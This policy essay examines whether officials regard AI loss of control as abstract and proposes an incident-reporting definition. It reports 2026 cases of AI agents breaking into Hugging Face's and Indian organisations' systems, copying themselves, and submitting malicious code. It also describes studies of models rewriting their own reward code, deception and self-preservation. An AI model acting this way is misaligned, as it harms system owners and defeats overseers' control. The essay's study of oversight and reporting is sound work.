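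California sued OpenAI on 16 November under a state law against unfair business practices. Its complaint refers to "loss-of-control incidents", although no one is known to have been injured at Hugging Face and the state's own reporting rule requires death or injury. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of their agents more than 80 times during testing. California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report any of those incidents if they hurt nobody and did not meet the deception test, but a rule based on the Chinese glossary's definition would probably have required it to report them all. The state complains that OpenAI still refuses to give it detailed information about all the incidents.

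## Whether officials still regard the risk as abstract

In published research, officials rarely dismiss loss of control outright, but they tend to rank it below misuse or job losses, and many doubt that their governments would know how to respond. The evidence is thin, though. Most of it comes from Britain and the United States, campaigners gathered or paid for much of it, and nearly all of it predates the disclosure in July 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

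### Five complaints in one word

An official who calls loss of control abstract could have any of these complaints in mind:

- Nobody has seen it happen.
- Nobody can say how likely it is, so it is hard to weigh against floods or bank failures.
- No ministry is responsible for it.
- A ministry is responsible, but there is nothing it could order anyone to do.
- It sounds like science fiction, and raising it might embarrass a minister.

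Someone who believes the danger is real can still complain that no ministry is responsible for it or that there is no specific action to order. The complaints also have different remedies. A documented escape would show that AI systems can escape, but not who should respond. A law could make a regulator responsible even if nobody knew how likely an escape was.

The complaint about likelihood has good scientific support. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, 2026) described the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control as unusually ambiguous for policymakers.

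### "Too far out": interviews from 2019 and 2020

The best early evidence comes from *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, in which two political scientists at the University of Warwick, Nathan and Hyams (2021), report on 16 interviews with people working on AI or biotechnology. They spoke to civil servants from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and to people in companies and civil society. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes and covered the dangers of new technology over the next 50 to 100 years and how well governments were preparing for them.

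Nathan and Hyams call their first theme "scepticism", but their interviewees doubted that governments could manage a catastrophe, not that one could happen. When asked about a big international crisis involving AI, one person who had written AI policy replied, "I'm not sure…what the response would be". Several interviewees thought governments would improve only after a disaster, much as the United States rethought its domestic security after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

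Under "realism", the interviewees explained why they expected so little. They said international civil servants respond to their mandates, the news cycle and agencies competing for the same money. One interviewee compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have no time to think beyond the next task. These complaints are about who is responsible and what means they have to act.

Interviewees also raised the association with science fiction. One said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and would strike officials as "too far out", and suggested calling it "tail end risk mitigation" instead. A former civil servant hoped that in three to five years they could mention existential risk to a four-star general without being looked at "like I'm a doomsday prepper". That period ended by 2025. In September 2026 a retired three-star general, Jack Shanahan, co-wrote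 the foreword to a survey that asked national security officials about losing control of AI.

Other interviewees had more practical difficulties with vague language. A leading AI policymaker found it hard to have a meaningful conversation in very general terms. Another said that when a health ministry asks for money for "preparedness", the treasury asks what the word means and what return the money will bring. Budget officials have no standard definition of it. Loss of control has a dozen definitions, and a digital ministry that asked for money to prevent it would probably face the same questions.

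Sixteen interviewees cannot represent officials worldwide, and Nathan and Hyams do not suggest that they do. The interviews also covered catastrophes in general, including pandemics, so they provide little evidence of how seriously anyone took loss of control of AI.

### What politicians say in public and in private

Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), which YouGov carried out in June 2023, a few months before the Bletchley summit, found that 44% of British MPs were optimistic about AI but only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. The survey result does not directly measure views on loss of control, but MPs who do not understand a technology may well find all its risks abstract.

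Later that year Husan Chahal, a researcher at OpenAI, was comparing how officials in the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India and the Netherlands saw AI's risks. Chahal had found that only Britain discussed long-term existential risks in its policy documents. *Interview with OpenAI Researcher Husan Chahal*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, shows that such documents can be a misleading guide to what officials discuss. In it, Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, replied that people in the ministry talked explicitly about the "probability of doom", extinction risks and limits on chips.

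Tang did not doubt the risk but did have complaints. Tang said governments find risks to society "difficult, if not impossible" to measure and therefore need people outside government to report what they see, as happened in Taiwan with air pollution. Tang had signed a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but observed that it proposed no specific action. Tang's views are a poor guide to those of other ministers, however, because Tang had worked in the technology industry and drew a contrast in the interview with "a normal policymaker".

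Chahal's study might have shown whether officials elsewhere were equally candid. But according to a transcript on archive.tw, Chahal thought it might never be openly published because of confidentiality agreements with the officials. Officials may speak more freely under such agreements, but outsiders must then rely on documents that leave out much of what officials think.

Some British politicians have since taken a public position. ControlAI, which campaigns against the extinction risk from superintelligence, began briefing lawmakers in September 2024 and asking them to sign a statement. It had briefed just over 70 by mid-May 2025, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, one of its advisers. Of the larger group covered in ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, 42% were MPs, 35% were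 members of the House of Lords, and 22% sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an outside assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 lawmakers wanted the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security.

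This is good evidence that a British politician can now talk about the risk without sounding alarmist, but much weaker evidence of what a typical politician thinks. The signatories are a small minority of the well over a thousand members of the two houses of Parliament. Those who agreed to meet a group that warns of extinction were probably more receptive than their colleagues, and signing required little of them. The figures also don't show whether the Hugging Face break-in brought the campaign new support, since it already had 125 supporters in May.

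### What 111 American practitioners expect

The largest survey, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), polled 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% worked for the US government or had done so, with a median of ten years' service. The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

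The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%, and only 13% of respondents put it below 10%. But the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, which is too wide to settle the complaint about likelihood, because a budget official would still not know how much to spend.

The answers may vary partly because respondents interpreted the question differently. A respondent who pictured a few agents running uncontrolled on rented servers could reasonably answer 75%, while one who pictured an AI system taking over the country might answer 15%. Other answers suggest that many had something short of a catastrophe in mind. Only 26% thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the risk of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

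The respondents worried more about misuse. When they chose the three greatest threats from AI to American security, 72% included misuse by adversaries and 51% included automated disinformation. People gradually ceding agency to AI systems, which is close to passive loss of control, tied for third place at 39%. In written comments, respondents worried about losing track of what they had handed over to AI and about which human skills would weaken as a result. Officials can observe both in their own offices, so these problems may seem less abstract than a model that copies itself.

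The survey most strongly supports the complaints about responsibility and levers. Respondents wrote that the government had no framework, threshold or process for deciding what to do about a warning sign. They were also asked whether operators could detect that an AI agent had exceeded its limits, step in and restore safe behaviour. About a quarter thought this difficult or impossible, and 48% said it depended entirely on how people had set up the system.

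Agreeing that the risk is too high does not settle what to do about it. Only 56 people estimated both the likelihood of a catastrophe and the highest likelihood society should accept. Of these, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. Of everyone asked about a limit, 24% were too unsure to name one.

A minority of respondents found the whole discussion too abstract. One did not think artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly everything) or superintelligence were "useful constructs to inform policy". Others suspected that companies defined these terms to attract investment. An official who complains about hype in this way could still want strict limits on the systems the armed forces already use. Some respondents thought that people were overestimating the gains from present AI and underestimating its risks.

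The institute invited 350 people, drawn from its own contacts and people they suggested, and paid participants $150. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may over-represent people who already consider AI important, and that the results probably don't apply to other countries. The published figures also combine the answers of serving officials with those of former officials, who are freer to criticise. The last answers came in six days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the survey is best read as a baseline for what came afterwards.

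The popular image of the risk as a robot uprising had not disappeared either. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) about a framework for tracking warning signs, the interviewer began with a robot uprising and a science-fiction film, and Tkeshelashvili explained that the risk in 2026 was not about robots.

### How job losses became concrete in China

In early 2024 and again in early 2026, Matt Sheehan asked about a dozen influential people in Chinese AI policy to rank AI's risks by how much they worried about each over the coming decade. The participants inform government regulation and company policy. AI's effect on jobs rose from sixth of seven in 2024 to second in 2026, almost level with misinformation in first place, and both were far ahead of the rest (Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*).

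Catastrophic risk was one of the options. Sheehan does not give its rank, but it must have come well behind those two. Participants may still have considered the risk real, because a ranking forces people to put something lower down. Sheehan calls the exercise "very unscientific" and warns of selection bias.

The rise of job losses in the ranking shows what can make officials take up a risk they had neglected. In 2024, Baidu was introducing driverless taxis in Wuhan. A local taxi company published a letter accusing technology firms of taking drivers' livelihoods, and a couple of weeks later one of the driverless taxis hit a pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt. The argument spread across Chinese social media. Several people in the policy community independently told Sheehan that the episode had changed official thinking about AI and jobs.

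A Chinese national plan for spreading AI through the economy then called for assessments of the risk to employment, and a voluntary national standard on how to conduct them soon followed. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised further documents, and in March China's new five-year plan mentioned AI's effect on employment. Beijing's labour authorities also publicised a case in which an arbitrator ruled that a company may not dismiss somebody just because AI can now do the job.

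Officials could respond to job losses without first agreeing on the probability of mass unemployment, because they had an identifiable group of angry people, a responsible ministry and a labour law they could apply. These advantages are all weaker for loss of control. When an agent breaks into a company's servers, the victims are mostly a few engineers and some customers who may never hear of it, and it is less obvious which ministry they should complain to.

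Comparable surveys or interviews with officials in India, Brazil and African countries are hard to find. Researchers therefore have to infer those governments' views largely from their documents and public remarks, and Tang's interview is a reason to be careful with that method.

### What the October review found

A review of laboratory evidence that Uuk and colleagues published in October 2026 reached a verdict of "weakly plausible", which gives some support to officials who say there is no proof of the danger. The review's first two authors work at the Future of Life Institute, so one might have expected a more alarming verdict.

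Three authors separately scored each of the 19 studies on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote. They classed a study's evidence as speculative if it received even one score of "insufficient", however striking its result.

Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible: agency, persuasion, self-preservation, strategic deception, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how people score it. In one study of reward hacking, researchers trained models on tasks that were progressively easier to cheat at. Some models then rewrote the code that calculated their own reward. They did so in fewer than 1% of attempts, but further training did not eliminate the behaviour.

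The evidence on self-replication was only speculative, because one study found that models could copy themselves, while another found that they fell short on the necessary steps. Situational awareness, the eighth property, was the one judged weakly implausible.

The ratings depend on how strict the scorer is. Strategic deception would be the only property still rated weakly plausible under stricter scoring, while more generous scoring would raise both deception and agency to highly plausible. Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured dramatic results, and they left out passive loss of control. They did not combine the eight ratings into an overall probability because nobody has shown how the properties interact.

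The review nevertheless advises governments to keep monitoring the risk. The low ratings mostly reflect weak tests rather than sound tests that found nothing. The models studied were already a generation old, and a mistake could be irreversible, whereas poor evidence can be improved. Tests of persuasion and self-replication also help governments guard against misuse. The review therefore offers its ratings as "a monitoring baseline, not a risk ceiling", but it also warns regulators not to take resources away from risks with stronger evidence.

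A finance ministry could object that this reasoning never lets a government stop looking for the risk. Uuk and colleagues tell regulators to expect less mature evidence for loss of control than for risks with simpler causes, so a lack of good evidence would not count for much against it. The objection has some force because the review doesn't specify a result that would justify stopping, though it does show that evidence can point the other way, as it did for situational awareness. An agency could deal with this by deciding in advance which test results would lead it to spend less.

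The review also shows that governments assign responsibility for loss of control differently. South Korea's AI safety institute has it in its mandate, while its American counterpart focuses mainly on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and similar weapons. An official who says that loss of control is nobody's job is therefore closer to the truth in the United States than in South Korea.

The search for studies ended in August 2025, so the ratings don't reflect any of the incidents of 2026. In the Hugging Face break-in, agents acted against a real company that had not agreed to take part, which did not happen in any of the 19 studies. The break-in makes reward hacking outside the laboratory look considerably more plausible, since the agents were trying to get a passing score, but it is much weaker evidence about self-preservation.

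### After the incidents

Officials can now point to a case of loss of control if they use the UN scientific panel's definition, but not if they use the International AI Safety Report's.

Officials' reactions nonetheless differed in kind from the doubts of 2020. In the United States, a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Officials take the same steps after an accident at a chemical plant. In Britain, the directors of the AI Security Institute warned the prime minister in writing about the limits of existing control methods. India's IT minister decided that AI's risks now required a law.

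Other officials accept that the risk exists but favour speed because they consider falling behind more dangerous. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". More evidence that agents misbehave might change that judgement, but so might evidence that America's rivals were slowing down.

Officials' public language is a poor measure of whether they regard the risk as abstract, because it changes so quickly. In 2023 governments at Bletchley warned of catastrophic harm. Two years later the G7, a group of rich democracies, issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety" (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). By the end of 2026 Andy Burnham was warning of a tipping point. Officials' private beliefs probably did not change direction that often.

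### Whether more than the speeches changed

Laws change more slowly than speeches, so they should be better evidence. In March 2026, before the break-in, 11 British MPs from three parties proposed an amendment that would give ministers last-resort powers over data centres and AI models. It would also require a report on the causes of AI emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, it was the first proposed British legislation to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national security. The Commons had not yet considered it when that assessment was written.

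Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a separate bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time.

Governments mostly responded to the incidents with powers they already had. California sued OpenAI, and the European Commission threatened recalls. A lawsuit takes years of lawyers' time and the state could lose, so California's officials presumably think the problem is real. The lack of new laws doesn't yet reveal much about officials' views, since few legislatures could pass one within five months of an incident.

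The EU began enforcing its rules with far fewer evaluators than the scientists who drafted them had wanted, which suggests less urgency. Britain has at least addressed part of the complaint about responsibility, because Burnham will chair a Cabinet committee on AI.

Budgets are harder to interpret, because funding can change without the politician responsible changing their mind. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees helped a senior congressional aide change a few words in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to research on the ethics of catastrophic risk. The aide was persuaded, but the interviewee said the member of Congress didn't "really actually care or understand these issues".

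Exercises might provide more evidence, and they are inexpensive, but governments have published little about any they have held on loss of control. A government could spend an afternoon simulating an agent that had copied itself from a tax office onto servers at two private companies. Within an hour, officials would have to work out who could order the companies to disconnect those servers, and whether that person could be reached at a weekend. If they could not agree on a name, those who complained that no ministry was responsible for the risk would have been right.

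## What a shared international definition would need

Governments could agree on loss of control in at least four ways. They could adopt a single definition, keep their own definitions and publish a guide to the differences, set thresholds for what a model can do, or list the events that one government must report to another. A list of events looks the most promising, because officials could use it without first agreeing on what control means. But it would leave out a lot, including any loss of control that happens slowly.

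### One agreed text

The OECD's definition of an AI system is the most successful shared definition in AI policy. The OECD's members, mostly rich democracies, adopted it in 2019 and revised it in November 2023. It describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI and human rights use almost the same words, and California's frontier AI law uses a close variant.

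The definition was easy to share because it determines only which software a law covers, and each legislature then chose which duties to impose. Even so, the European Commission had to publish guidelines in February 2025 explaining which software it covered, since basic sales forecasting software also turns input into predictions.

Efforts to define "meaningful human control" of weapons were much less successful. Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the phrase in 2013, and diplomats in Geneva began discussing autonomous weapons the next year. American military policy uses "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead, which lets commanders decide how much judgement suits each weapon. In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but only those with several extreme features, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. Few generals would want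 such a weapon, so the ban would have limited China very little. Governments had agreed 11 guiding principles by 2019, but five years later they still had no treaty or agreed definition.

The main difference was that no country had to give anything up by accepting the OECD's definition, whereas a strict reading of "meaningful human control" could have made some countries' weapons illegal. Governments would probably find it easy to agree on a single definition of loss of control for a declaration, and hard to agree on one that decided when a company must withdraw a model. They could also evade a binding definition by setting conditions that hardly any event would meet, as China's proposal did. The wording of the 2026 International AI Safety Report carries some of that risk, because a government can nearly always argue that regaining control is not yet impossible.

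### Parallel definitions with a guide

The Brookings and Tsinghua glossaries show that experts can write parallel definitions. A guide based on them could stop an American official from mistaking a Chinese warning about weapons knowledge for a report that an AI agent has escaped. Any government could accept such a guide, since none would have to change its own usage. That would also make the guide very easy to evade, because a government that wanted to keep quiet about an escape could cite its own definition as recorded in the guide.

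A better guide would compare cases as well as words. Each government could publish its judgment on whether the same 20 short descriptions count as loss of control. One might describe an agent that copies itself to a rented server and then does nothing. Each case that the United States and China both counted would give them a small agreement to build on. But ministries would have to publicly endorse the answers.

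### Capability thresholds

Governments can use a threshold to decide which models need extra precautions before anything goes wrong. For example, they could agree that a developer must isolate any model that can set up a working copy of itself without help. They would not have to agree on whether such a model is out of control or how likely it is to try to copy itself.

Britain's AI Security Institute and the OECD discussed thresholds with AI companies and people from the nuclear and aviation industries at the Paris summit in February 2025. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives an example from American aviation rules, under which the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can test an AI model to that standard. A laboratory that ran 1,000 realistic trials without an escape could be 95% confident only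 that the true rate was below about 3 in 1,000. It would need about three billion clean trials to support the aviation figure, and the model would have to behave in those trials as it does in ordinary use. Aircraft engineers can estimate such small risks by combining the known failure rates of individual parts, but a model has no equivalent parts. Some participants at the Paris discussion objected that the nuclear industry was also new when discussion of its thresholds began.

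Thresholds based on capability are more practical because a tester can check them. But the participants in Paris warned that there is less evidence on autonomy than on cybercrime, and that any threshold contains a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. A precise number can hide that judgement. The participants also left open how to prevent gaming of the tests. A company could test its model half-heartedly, and the model could hide what it can do.

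Computing power is easier to measure. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, supports an international reference band of 10^26 to 10^27 operations, paired with evidence of unusual capabilities. The band comes from the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank. Governments could use it to decide which models to examine but not what to look for, and a developer could stay below it by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers.

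The EU, South Korea and the companies that already publish thresholds could probably accept such an agreement. The United States might accept a voluntary one. Donald Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 under which developers would offer the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, but it rejects compulsory licensing. China also tests models before release, but it does not belong to the network whose testers check each other's methods.

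### What nuclear accidents suggest about reporting

The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 led governments to agree within five months on a convention that requires a country to warn others about an accident that may spread dangerous radioactive material across a border. It also led the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's nuclear agency to introduce a severity scale in 1990. The scale runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below, but the duty to warn does not depend on an accident's rating.

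That separation has proved sensible. The Japanese authorities rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 and then level 5 in March 2011, and raised it to level 7, the highest, only in April. If neighbouring countries had been entitled to a warning only at level 7, they would have waited a month. A duty to report only those losses of control that are "extremely costly" to reverse would also delay warnings until the cost of reversal was known.

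The scale also covers failed safeguards. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002, workers found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. No radiation escaped, but the event was still rated level 3. Most of the definitions of loss of control have no comparable category for near misses.

The nuclear system depends on governments reporting on themselves, which they don't always do. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its plant there was responsible, and no other government admitted a release. An AI agent would be easier to hide. A country can measure radiation in its own air, but the Indian organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 hadn't noticed the intrusions.

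GCSP's article proposes a standard list of AI incidents: theft of a model's weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failed biological safeguards, deception that gets past safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits, and "a significant loss of control". The last item repeats the undefined term that the list was supposed to replace. "Behaviour outside intended limits" is broad enough to include minor errors, such as an agent forgetting to order fruit for a supermarket. The article also seems to overstate how far governments agree, since it wrongly counts Brazil among the countries that have passed a law.

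### A draft and the objections to it

A narrower definition might read:

> A company or public body must notify its government within 24 hours if it has good reason to believe that one of its AI systems, without anyone ordering it to, has (1) entered a computer system without the owner's permission, (2) copied itself to a computer where its operator had not allowed it to run, or (3) kept acting for more than ten minutes after an authorised person told it to stop. The duty applies during tests, and whether or not anyone is harmed. Reporting is not an admission of fault.

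The numbers are arbitrary. The draft definition covers the Hugging Face break-in, which met the first condition, and an idle copy of a model on a rented server. It leaves out the supermarket's AI agent and the terrorist who gets an answer about nerve agents. It also appears to leave out Claude Mythos 5's malicious code in AISI's July test, because anyone is allowed to submit code to an open project. Including attempts in the definition would cover that case, but companies would then have to report a great many failed attempts.

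No government has commented on this draft, so the objections below are inferred from positions that governments have already taken.

European officials might first raise the deadline. The EU's code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and negotiators there would not want two deadlines for the same event. EU data protection law already allows 72 hours for reporting a breach of personal data, and GCSP's article suggests the same period. The draft could allow 72 hours once a company has stopped the system and keep 24 hours for a system that is still running. The AI Act's exclusion of models used only for research before release is a harder problem. The Commission would need a change in the law to impose the reporting duty on every laboratory. Members of the European Parliament might also ask why the list omits discrimination. The best answer is that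 the list covers emergencies, and a biased hiring program needs an investigation more than an immediate report.

China would probably object that the draft ignores half of what *shikong* means. Negotiators could add a separate category for failed safeguards that give someone serious help with a weapon, labelled as misuse so that recipients know what kind of warning they are getting. Chinese officials would also worry that a report might reveal how capable a Chinese model is, or give the United States a reason for new export controls. The draft could limit reports to what happened, which addresses were affected and how to block the agent. That would not stop the United States from using the information in a decision about chips, and the US government is unlikely to promise not to. Both countries would have something to report, because the incidents of summer 2026 involved both American and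 Chinese models, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*.

None of the draft's three conditions concerns what a chatbot says, so the draft would give censors no support, whereas a promise to keep AI "under human control" would.

India would object that the warning goes to the company's own government. If a Californian company's AI agent broke into a hospital's systems in Chennai, American officials might take a week to decide whether to tell India. The draft would need another sentence requiring the company to tell the affected country's cybersecurity agency at the same time. This would help India more than anything else in the text, but American companies would probably resist it most, since they could have to deal with dozens of foreign agencies after a single incident. India's guidelines also favoured reporting without fear of penalties, so its officials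 might want protection for small firms that report promptly.

Even with those changes, companies and governments could evade the duty. A company that keeps poor records will rarely meet the "good reason to believe" standard. A government could disguise a deliberate attack as an accident by reporting that nobody had ordered it. The definition also leaves out passive loss of control, which would not meet any of the three conditions.

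### The case for waiting

The OECD's experience partly supports the argument that the science is too young for a common definition. Its 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives", and the 2023 revision dropped "human-defined", partly because systems can also learn objectives that nobody wrote down. An American law from the winter of 2020–21 had copied the older wording and kept it after the revision. A treaty that fixed the meaning of loss of control in 2027 could become outdated just as fast, and would be harder to amend.

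This is a good reason not to write a theory of misalignment into a treaty. It applies much less to a list of events, because whether an agent entered a computer without permission does not depend on why it did so. Governments could also agree to review the list every year.

A common definition might also benefit the companies that help write it. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called in June 2026 for an American-led coalition to set AI rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). These companies know far more than most ministries about how agents fail, so officials will need their advice. But they could recommend thresholds that their own models meet, or tests that only a large company can afford. A duty to report three kinds of event would cost companies much less than such tests and would not require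 a licence.

Delay is the most serious worry. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law. Diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and if the talks on AI took as long, British companies could go all that time without a legal duty to report an escape. Governments can instead write their own definitions first, as California and the EU did, and a later agreement could build on what they have learned.

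Chatham House (2026) suggested in March that rapid progress may only become possible once inaction does too much harm to governments and companies, and gave Chernobyl and the financial crisis of 2007–08 as precedents. Work done before a disaster can still speed up agreement afterwards. The 1986 convention was quick partly because the nuclear agency had published guidelines on reportable events in January 1985, more than a year before the Chernobyl explosion. The guidelines were not binding, but negotiators could start from them.

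### The Manchester Compact as a route

Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree the Compact in 2027, and his four principles include quick reporting of incidents. At the United Nations in September 2026, he offered Britain as an "honest broker" that would draw up "a single set of global principles and standards", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He seems to be proposing one agreed text, which is the form most likely to end up vague or stall in negotiations.

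Burnham's government is apparently following the example of Gordon Brown, who brought rich countries together to strengthen financial regulation after the crash of 2008. The Greek news site Enikos (2026), summarising a report by Politico, describes Burnham's plan as a "coalition of the willing" that must overcome American reservations, Chinese ambitions and disagreements within the British government. Brown had the advantage that by 2009 every finance ministry could see the losses in its own accounts, whereas most governments have not yet found a rogue AI agent in their systems.

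Foreign governments have said little publicly about the Compact, so any estimate of their reactions has to rest on what they have said about related plans. Norway and Finland launched an initiative for international control of AI the day before Burnham's UN speech, and more than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*. These governments seem the most likely to support the Compact, though they may wonder why they need a second project. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn that competing regimes led by the G7 and China could split AI standards, and that new international bodies could have little substance.

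The United States is the main obstacle. Trump told the same UN meeting, hours before Burnham spoke, that he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence". *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official had already said the United States would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The administration also reportedly planned to tell the countries in its own AI partnership that they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives". If American officials count the Compact as one, some of Britain's allies might have to choose between it and the American partnership.

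American opposition to ground rules for AI is less firm than it looks. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported divisions within the administration, and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) described the White House and its allies as "lonely" in their opposition. The United States has also proposed incident alerts to China. A list of reportable events would extend that idea to more countries without requiring a new body, because national cybersecurity agencies could exchange the reports.

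China's response is harder to predict. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2024 that China's leaders had repeatedly praised the Bletchley summit, and a text on human control would fit what Xi Jinping has said since. But on 4 November 2026, after British cybersecurity officials warned about Chinese hacking with AI, a foreign ministry spokeswoman said that Britain was harming its "credibility when it comes to cooperation on global AI security governance". She wanted the UN to write new rules for AI's cybersecurity risks, according to Xinhua's *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK* (2026). She was not talking about the Compact, but Beijing may prefer a forum where it has more support than it does in the G20.

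Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, made a narrower offer in Doha on 5 December. She still described China as a security challenge but argued that "we can agree on crisis hotlines and incident reporting", as quoted in Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026). She announced no agreement. She also wanted independent tests before release because "released models cannot be recalled", according to Constantin (2026), in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*. Her proposal is more specific than anything in the four principles.

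*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the support of both the United States and China. That is surely right for limits on what companies may build, because neither government would want to fall behind the other. But rivals can accept a shared duty to warn, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they signed the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on the day it opened for signature.

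A reporting agreement could start without the United States and China, though it would be weaker. Britain, the EU, Japan and India could require any company that sells AI in their markets to report the three kinds of event, including those in its laboratories at home. OpenAI and Google would have a strong commercial reason to comply, but a Chinese company that offers its model only as a free download would have much less. The US and Chinese governments would also have no obligation to share what they knew.

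Britain would also have to settle its own position. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found ministers struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. G20 texts need every member's consent, and the ministers in Chapel Hill secured it by leaving out human control. AISI's proposed standards, due before the leaders meet in Miami, will show whether Britain wants to define an event or only a principle. Diplomats could find out fairly quickly whether Washington and Beijing are willing to report an agent that enters a foreign computer without permission, while they could argue for years about whether AI "does what we want".
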